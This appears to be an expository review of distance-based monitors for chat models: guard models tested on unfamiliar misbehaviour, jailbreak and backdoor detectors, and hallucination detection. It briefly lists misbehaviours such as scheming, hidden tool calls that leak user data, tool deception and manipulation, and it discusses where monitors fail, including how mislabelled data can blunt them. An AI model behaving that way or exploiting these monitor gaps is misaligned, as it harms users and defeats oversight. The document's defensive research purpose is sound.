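Developers of chat models often run a second model, called a guard model, that is trained to recognise unsafe conversations. A guard model can miss kinds of misbehaviour that were absent from its training data. A distance score might catch some of them, because it needs no examples of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues used a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to measure how much a distance score adds to a guard model and how many false alarms it causes.

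### Testing on unfamiliar misbehaviour

Commercial guard models learn from so many safety examples that researchers struggle to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. A language model answered questions from an existing collection with a requested level of harmful intent, and a second model rated the results, which gave each conversation a safe or unsafe label. The test conversations covered seven kinds of misbehaviour that the training set left out:

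- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example in a cipher, and gets a harmful answer.
- **Missing-tool deception:** the assistant pretends that a nonexistent tool exists or that a failed tool call worked.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone else.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
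- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling answers:** the assistant subtly encourages the user to do things that will hurt them.

To check that these were new, they used a language model to search samples of the training data for each kind. The language model matched 7.8% of the guard model's training conversations to the description of controlling answers, and at most 2.9% to any other description. Most of these matches were wrong.

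For the distance score, they fitted an ordinary Gaussian to the guard model's activations on safe conversations, using the last token in the final hidden layer. They then added the two scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × distance.

The weight λ is needed because the distances are much larger than the guard model's scores. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they did not use the unfamiliar kinds to tune it.

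### How much the distance adds

The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate for guard models based on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The last column also includes perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text.

| Conversations | Guard model alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
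| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing-tool deception | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling answers | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Across the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, adding the distance raised recall from 31.3% to 38.1%, and jailbreaks account for almost two fifths of that gain. On insecure code, the combined score was barely better than flagging 1% of conversations at random, which would give a recall of 1%.

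The distance also raised the average for the other five base models that Feng and colleagues tried, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. With both extra scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model reached 36.7%, slightly more than the 36.0% that a 32-billion-parameter guard model from the same family reached without them.

The gain depends on how many false alarms the developer can accept. In a separate comparison, the distance added 1.2 points at a 0.5% false positive rate and 12.2 points at 2%. The figures at 1% in that comparison differ slightly from those in the table. These thresholds are imprecise because the test set has 2,160 safe conversations, and only 11 of them can be flagged at the strictest threshold.

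### Why some failures stay hidden

When Feng and colleagues plotted the top principal components of their largest Qwen guard model's activations, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and unfamiliar sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near the same line. Their explanation is that a network can collapse distinctions that did not matter in its training, so an unfamiliar conversation gets activations similar to those of familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues found the same effect when they tested a classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks with dogs.

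This explanation does not fully account for the weakest results. Conversations with insecure code or tool calls lay far from the line, yet the combined score flagged fewer than 4% of them in that model. Feng and colleagues point out that these conversations had the largest relative gains, but recall for insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, and any rise from zero is infinite in relative terms. The distance added more percentage points for sycophancy (6.5). The guard model may have rated code and tool calls so safe that even a fairly large distance could not push the sum over the threshold. Recall for the distance alone would help to settle this, but the published results include the distance only in combination with the guard model.

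Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation. A sycophantic answer raises that average because it contains many surprising words of praise, but a lie about a tool call may differ from an honest report in only a few words and so barely change it. This may be why adding perplexity to the distance reduced recall on both kinds of tool deception.

Nearly all of the distance's benefit came from one combination of model and token, the trained guard model's last-token activations, which gave the 44.8% in the table. Averaging the guard model's activations over tokens gave 39.3%, and taking the maximum of each coordinate gave 40.6%. Activations from the original Gemma model gave between 39.3% and 40.0% with any of the three methods. Feng and colleagues suggest that the best combination works because the guard model makes its prediction from the last token, so training concentrates safety information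 there. They compared the combinations on the test conversations, so the 44.8% may be slightly optimistic.

Fine-tuning is not always necessary. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) fitted a single regularised Gaussian to activations from unmodified models. The AUROC rose with model size, including in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But the anomalous texts were requests outside an assistant's supported categories or text from other collections. These differ in subject or source, which a general language model represents anyway. Detecting a lie in an otherwise ordinary conversation is probably harder.

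Training on examples of a related failure raised recall on tool deception much more than the distance did. When Feng and colleagues added hidden tool calls to the guard model's training data, recall on missing-tool deception rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. When they added all six other kinds of misbehaviour, recall on hidden tool calls rose from 2.8% to 40.7%. Recall on insecure code stayed below 2% even when they added all the other kinds.

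### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations like those in the reference set, as the alarms on harmless Swahili conversations showed. Feng and colleagues compared several monitors on 500 of these machine-translated conversations without changing the thresholds.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged | Average recall on misbehaviour |
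|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| With distance | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| With distance and perplexity | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| With distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set | 7.6% | 44.8% |

A developer could not deploy the distance score in this form to Swahili speakers, but the fix was easy and did not reduce average recall. The guard model's perfect result may be less reassuring than it looks, because the test had no harmful Swahili conversations. It therefore does not show whether the guard model works in Swahili or simply flags nothing in that language.

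*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this one. The performance of a detector fitted only to safe English text varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages. The detector checks how a text's embedding relates to its nearest neighbours in three embedding models, instead of using a Mahalanobis distance. If those models place translations near each other, a change of language would stand out less. However, the paper's general test procedure takes harmful texts from each benchmark and safe texts from the collections used for the reference set. If the multilingual test did the same, a detector that flagged every non-English text would also have scored well.

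In a smaller demonstration with 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, Ganguly and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.944 with a Mahalanobis distance on embeddings, compared with 0.733 for straight-line distance. Using the covariance can thus improve the score substantially, even when the embeddings come from a separate model.

### How 20 examples can change the fit

Masking helps to explain the repair, because a tight group that makes up a share ε of the reference set can add at most (1 − ε)/ε to its members' d². Feng and colleagues do not report how many of their 85,164 training conversations were safe. If all of them were, the 20 Swahili conversations would make up 0.023% of the reference set, and the limit would be about 4,260. If half were safe, the limit would be about 2,130.

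Suppose the centre of the Swahili conversations was originally at a distance of 300. Adding the 20 examples to the 85,164 safe conversations would reduce this to 64, within the typical range of 50 to 100.

Masking is probably not the whole explanation. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 coordinates per activation, and for Gaussian data with that many dimensions, d² has a standard deviation of only about 85. A group that added 4,000 to d² would still be obvious. Since the repair worked so well, either the real distances must have varied much more than a Gaussian's, or the guard model's confidence that the conversations were safe must have offset the remaining distance. The 20 examples also differ from one another, so they widen the fit in several directions that matter for Swahili.

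### Why a robust fit could undo the repair

A robust fit would probably treat the 20 Swahili conversations as outliers. The table continues the example. Its values are calculated from the formulas, assuming Gaussian data and ignoring estimation error, and are not experimental results.

| Fit | Distance to the centre of the Swahili conversations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, no Swahili examples | 300 |
| Ordinary, 20 Swahili examples | 64 |
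| Student-t weights with ν = 5, 20 Swahili examples | 155 |
| MCD with h = 0.75n, 20 Swahili examples | 300 |

The MCD would drop all 20 examples in its first concentration step, because their d² under the ordinary fit is about twice that of a typical English conversation. The monitor would go back to flagging nearly all Swahili conversations, as if the developer had never added the examples. Student-t weights would undo part of the repair, because each Swahili example would end up with a weight of about 0.13.

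The repair works because even a small, distant group can change an ordinary fit. If 20 conversations of one harmful kind were mislabeled as safe, the fit would become more tolerant of that kind too. A language model assigned the labels in MOOD, and making this mistake in about one of every 4,000 conversations would be enough. A robust fit would prevent this, but it would also reject small groups that belong in the reference set.

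### Telling a rare group from contamination

Twenty harmless Swahili conversations and twenty mislabelled harmful ones could form equally tight groups at equal distances, so a developer cannot separate them by distance alone. The developer also needs information from outside the activations, such as the text, its language, where it came from and who checked the label.

The developer could reasonably use the robust fit for screening and a different fit for scoring. They would list the examples with the least weight, group them and have someone read a sample from each group. A reviewer who can read Swahili, or has a translation, would quickly see that the 20 conversations are harmless. The developer would then remove the harmful groups and run an ordinary fit on the rest, so that approved groups keep their full influence.

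Another option is to give each approved group its own centre and score new conversations by the distance to the nearest one, as image classifiers do with classes. The main English group could then keep a robust fit. But 20 Swahili examples are too few to locate a centre precisely in 3,584 dimensions. With Gaussian data and a known covariance, the error in the centre would add about 179 to the d² of new Swahili conversations, and a threshold meant to flag 1% of them would flag about 40%. With 200 examples, the threshold would flag about 1.6%.

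Neither approach helps with groups missing from the reference set. The next unfamiliar language would set off the same alarms until someone noticed and added examples.

### Detectors for prompts, layers and generated tokens

Several other recent detectors apply ordinary Mahalanobis distances to language models. Their results are not directly comparable because the tests used different models, attacks and false positive rates.

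| Detector | Threat | Detected or blocked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | Ten kinds of jailbreak prompt | 95.5% | about 3.5% |
| All-layer score | Three kinds of jailbreak prompt | 62–100% | 13–22% |
| All-layer score | Backdoor triggers | 96–99% on average | 12–16% on average |
| All-layer score | Text instructions hidden in emails or code questions | 100% | 13–19% |
| TrajGuard | Twelve kinds of jailbreak | about 95% | at most 1.5 points more than without it |

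*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as its guard model. The model computes a prompt's distance from the centre of the safe training prompts and from the centre of the unsafe ones, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. Unsafe prompts similar to those in the training data are therefore not flagged as anomalous, and the classifier has to catch them.

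Yang and colleagues' detector has far higher recall than the combined score has on MOOD, but its test was easier. During training, they used 17,176 other jailbreak prompts to teach the model to separate jailbreaks from ordinary text. The ordinary training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, so the detector may also have relied partly on the length and format of the jailbreaks. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances. New prompts tend to have larger distances than those used for the fit, which could explain why the false alarm rate was 3.5% instead of 1%.

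Each flagged prompt also triggers a small update to the guard model, which typically performed best on a new kind of jailbreak after two updates. Yang and colleagues tested these updates only with jailbreaks that the detector had flagged correctly. If the detector flagged a harmless Swahili prompt and the guard model was trained to treat it as unsafe, the guard model could learn to block Swahili.

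*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) measures how the last token's activation changes from each layer to the next. The method uses only 200 clean examples, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates, so it computes each layer's distance from the variances alone. It then combines the 28 to 48 layer scores in a second Mahalanobis distance, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The signal appeared at different depths for different threats, so no single layer would have detected them all.

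The tradeoff is a high false alarm rate, above the intended 10% for every threat. The backdoor averages also exclude two models that misbehaved even on ordinary prompts. As with Swahili, the reference set had to match the intended use. General instructions did not work as a reference for emails or code questions. Min and colleagues warn that wrong refusals may affect some groups of users more than others.

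The second step would be a practical place to try a robust fit. For a model with 32 layers, 200 examples give about six per coordinate, slightly above the rule of thumb for the MCD. Min and colleagues used clean examples and did not test contaminated ones.

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) computes distances while the model is writing its answer. It fits one Gaussian to harmless instructions and another to malicious ones. The score is the distance to the harmless centre minus the distance to the malicious one. Jailbreak prompts often looked harmless at first, but the activations moved towards the malicious region as the answer progressed. Because the method needs malicious examples, it measures resemblance to known harm as well as novelty.

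The monitor drops the most extreme scores from recent tokens and averages the rest, which makes the score somewhat robust to odd tokens but does not change the fitted covariance. If the score stays high for three tokens in a row, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether to stop the answer. Across four chat models, this reduced the attacks' average success rate from about 65% to 5%.

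The language model judge was needed to keep false alarms low. When Liu and colleagues removed it and stopped every answer the distance score flagged, the false positive rate on harmless requests rose by 18.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for the full system.

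## Detecting false or anomalous outputs from their representations

A chat model can give a false answer to a harmless question, and a monitor for unsafe conversations isn't designed to catch that error. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, divide such errors, called hallucinations, into two broad kinds. Some contradict or invent facts about the world, and others depart from the instructions or source text in the prompt.

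Distance scores might detect hallucinations because models tend to produce plausible but false answers when they lack knowledge, and questions on unfamiliar subjects may produce unusual activations. But a model can also be wrong about a familiar subject, and its activations may then look ordinary.

### A test on four kinds of hallucination

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks:

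- **RAGTruth:** the model summarises a text, answers a question about a passage or describes structured data. Human annotators marked every statement that the source did not support.
- **PreciseWikiQA:** the model answers short factual questions based on Wikipedia pages.
- **LongWiki:** the model writes a long answer, which counts as an error if too few of its claims have support in Wikipedia.
- **NonExistentRefusal:** the question concerns something that does not exist, and the model makes an error if it accepts the premise.

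A language model judged the answers on the last three tasks. The tested models were Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, which are small and old by current standards. Agnimo and colleagues chose them because RAGTruth has human annotations for only a few models.

To compute the distance scores, they averaged each answer's activations over its generated tokens and fitted location and scatter to 1,000 examples from the same task. They then scored about 2,000 other answers. The robust score was RDE, which Yoo and colleagues designed for altered texts by combining kernel PCA with the MCD.

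All three distance scores did badly. The ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distances were each among the five worst uncertainty scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and RDE was among the five worst in 7. The table gives the AUROC of the ordinary distance, then of RDE.

| Task | Errors among test answers | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 57–67% | 0.24 → 0.39 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.23 → 0.25 |
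| PreciseWikiQA | 86–93% | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| LongWiki | 74–89% | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.40 → 0.44 | 0.35 → 0.46 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 83–96% | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.52 |

The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a much better guide, with average AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.71 on the four tasks. It also needs no reference set.

### Why false answers had smaller distances

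Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucination is a typical output of the model, so it doesn't have to be far from the model's other answers. This would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not values as low as 0.18, which mean the distance was usually larger for the correct answer.

The makeup of the reference set probably explains part of this. Most answers in every test set were wrong, and the paper describes no step that removed wrong answers from the examples used for fitting. The smaller Llama model rejected the false premise in only 72 of its 2,000 test answers on NonExistentRefusal. If the reference set had a similar mix, the fitted centre lay among the invented answers, and the correct refusals looked anomalous. A robust fit cannot fix this, because it follows the majority of the examples.

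Answer length may also have affected the distances on RAGTruth. An average over 200 tokens contains less random variation than one over 50, so longer answers tend to lie closer to the centre. Longer answers also contained more hallucinations. For the larger Llama model, the share of answers with at least one hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. False answers could therefore have smaller distances simply because they were longer. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because on NonExistentRefusal the same model's errors were also longer than its refusals, yet had larger distances.

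On RAGTruth, the ordinary distance is wrong consistently enough to be useful in reverse. If a developer flagged the answers closest to the centre, the AUROCs would be 0.76, 0.67 and 0.77, which match or exceed the best of the other uncertainty scores for each model. But on NonExistentRefusal, reversing the distance would help with two models and hurt with the third. A developer would therefore need labelled errors to choose the direction, and the main advantage of a distance score is that it doesn't need them.

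### What the robust version changed

RDE had a higher AUROC than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in nine of the 12 combinations, a lower AUROC in two and an equal AUROC in the other. In six of the nine where RDE scored higher, both AUROCs were below 0.5, so RDE still did worse than chance. RDE's AUROC averaged 0.42, compared with 0.38 for the ordinary distance, and its highest was 0.59.

Even this small difference may not come from the MCD. RDE also reduces the number of dimensions, which accounted for most of its advantage on altered texts, and Agnimo and colleagues did not test the MCD and the reduction separately. The reduction could matter even more here because the ordinary fit had too little data. It used 1,000 answers, but each activation has 4,096 coordinates in the two 7-billion-parameter models and 5,120 in the larger Llama, so the covariance matrix has no inverse unless the software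 regularises it.

With so few examples, new answers can also lie much farther from the centre than any of the reference answers.

Another score in the same study suggests that this happened. It converts an answer's distance and perplexity into percentiles of the reference set and averages the two. Its AUROC matched that of perplexity alone to two decimal places in 11 of the 12 combinations and differed by 0.01 in the other, so the distance evidently contributed almost nothing. This is probably because nearly every test answer lay farther out than all the reference answers, which would put its distance at the 100th percentile.

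### Withholding doubtful answers

In selective generation, a system uses an uncertainty score to withhold its least reliable outputs. To measure how well this works, Agnimo and colleagues removed answers in order of their scores and tracked the average quality of those that remained. They scaled the result so that 1 is a perfect order and 0 is a random one. On RAGTruth, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance averaged −0.48 and RDE −0.41, so withholding the most distant answers left a worse set than withholding answers at random. The model's own probability scored 0.33, and answer length alone scored 0.40.

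Distances are more promising for selective generation when the input is unfamiliar. In Ren and colleagues' summarisation model, for example, the distance separated chat dialogues from BBC articles. A model that was not trained on dialogues may well summarise them badly, so withholding the summary is reasonable even though the distance has not detected a false statement. The same score would be unlikely to catch a wrong name in the summary of an ordinary BBC article.

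### When distance does predict errors

In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) got much better results by comparing each answer with correct answers to nearly the same problem. They used templates for problems in school mathematics, finance and engineering. One template is for calculating how long someone takes to peel and sauté a quantity of shrimp. The name, food and numbers change between versions, but the calculation stays the same.

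They took 100 templates from each of three collections and generated 1,000 versions of each template. For every template, the reference set was 200 correct answers to other versions of that template. They averaged the activations over the answer's tokens at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then fitted an ordinary Gaussian. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Edit distance counts the token changes needed to turn the answer into the most similar reference answer.

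| Score | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Edit distance | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Distance to tenth-nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

This model also has 4,096 coordinates, so the shortage of reference examples was even worse than in the hallucination study. A small reference set therefore cannot be the only reason for that study's failures. The contents of the set probably mattered more. Correct solutions to one problem follow much the same steps, so a wrong solution often departs from a narrow pattern. Edit distance worked nearly as well as the Mahalanobis distance, which suggests that much of this departure is visible in the text.

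Answers with larger distances also tended to contain worse errors. Mondorf and colleagues read answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and found that those with small distances were mostly correct, those with medium distances typically contained minor arithmetic mistakes, and those with large distances often went badly wrong.

They then searched for versions of the mathematics problems that gave the largest distances. After six rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's median accuracy on the selected versions fell to zero. The distance was thus useful for finding weaknesses before deployment, when a developer can check the answers.

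The method needs many correct answers to the same problem, which an open-ended chat service does not have. It suits repetitive work better, such as extracting the same fields from thousands of invoices. The AUROCs pool all the templates in a collection, so they may partly reflect differences between easy and hard problems rather than between right and wrong answers to the same problem.

A robust fit could be useful if a developer had many answers to one problem but could not check them. If the model usually got the problem right and its errors varied, the MCD would tend to keep the correct answers and discard the errors. But if the model usually made the same mistake, the MCD would keep it. Mondorf and colleagues avoided this risk by using only answers they knew to be correct.

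### Errors that change the whole output

The two studies suggest a distinction between errors that make an output unusual and errors that the model makes fluently and often. A fault that garbles text affects nearly every token. An answer on the wrong topic uses different vocabulary throughout. If a broken search component returns empty documents, the model may apologise for missing information in thousands of answers. All of these should shift the average activation, and a distance score has a reasonable chance of detecting them.

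A false date in a fluent biography may change only one or two tokens. In RAGTruth's annotations, 55% of the three models' answers with a hallucination had unsupported text in fewer than a tenth of their tokens. The average activation for each of these answers therefore came mostly from tokens with no marked error. Scoring each token separately would avoid this dilution, but it would help only if the false tokens' activations were themselves unusual.

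Whether a statement is true also depends on evidence outside the answer. Agnimo and colleagues included AlignScore, a separate model that estimates whether one text supports another. When it compared the short answers in PreciseWikiQA with the relevant Wikipedia pages, its average AUROC was 0.81, against 0.50 for the ordinary distance. The comparison is not a fair one, because AlignScore used information that the uncertainty scores lacked. But it suggests that a developer with a trustworthy source would do better to check answers against that source than to measure how typical they look.

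### Using embeddings of the finished text

Many developers use a model through an online service and cannot see its activations. They can still pass its outputs through a separate embedding model and look for outliers among the resulting vectors.

In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) tested this approach on existing text datasets, including news, social media posts and scientific publications. They took embeddings from older models such as BERT, three open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's embedding service. For models that give a vector for each token, they compared the plain average, a weighted average and the final token's vector. In all, they tried 33 embeddings per dataset.

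How well detection worked depended largely on the embedding. With embeddings from large language models, detectors based on deep learning did no better than simple ones, such as the distance to a text's nearest neighbours and Isolation Forest. Isolation Forest cuts the data at random places and treats a text as anomalous if a few cuts separate it from the rest. A developer should therefore probably compare several embedding models before trying a more complex detector.

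Xiao and Fan also found that the table of results had a simple structure, known as low rank. In the simplest case, each result would be one number for the quality of the embedding multiplied by another for the quality of the detector, so a few measurements would be enough to predict the rest. Real results are less regular, but they report that a subset of measurements can reliably predict performance on a new dataset or with a new detector. Choosing an embedding therefore takes fewer tests.

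The anomalies in such benchmarks, like spam among ordinary emails or abuse among film reviews, differ from the other texts in subject or style. False statements are harder to detect, because two biographies that differ only in a date have nearly the same meaning and so get similar embeddings. Output embeddings are therefore better suited to detecting malfunctions and changes of topic or language than to checking facts.

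A robust fit suits monitoring a deployed system this way better than it suits most of the experiments on activations, because the obvious reference set is a log of past outputs that nobody has checked in full. Xiao and Fan's definition of the task allows for an unchecked log, since it requires only that most of the reference texts be normal.

Suppose a faulty component produced 2% of the logged outputs and their embeddings form a tight, distant cluster. Under an ordinary fit, masking limits the cluster's contribution to its members' d² to 49, however far away the cluster is. With 768 Gaussian coordinates, the threshold for 1% false alarms is about 94 above the typical d², so the detector would miss most of the faulty outputs. The MCD could exclude the cluster, and would need only 3,840 logged outputs by the rule of thumb of five examples per coordinate. This is a calculation, not an experimental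 result. As with the Swahili conversations, someone would have to check that the rejected outputs were not merely rare.
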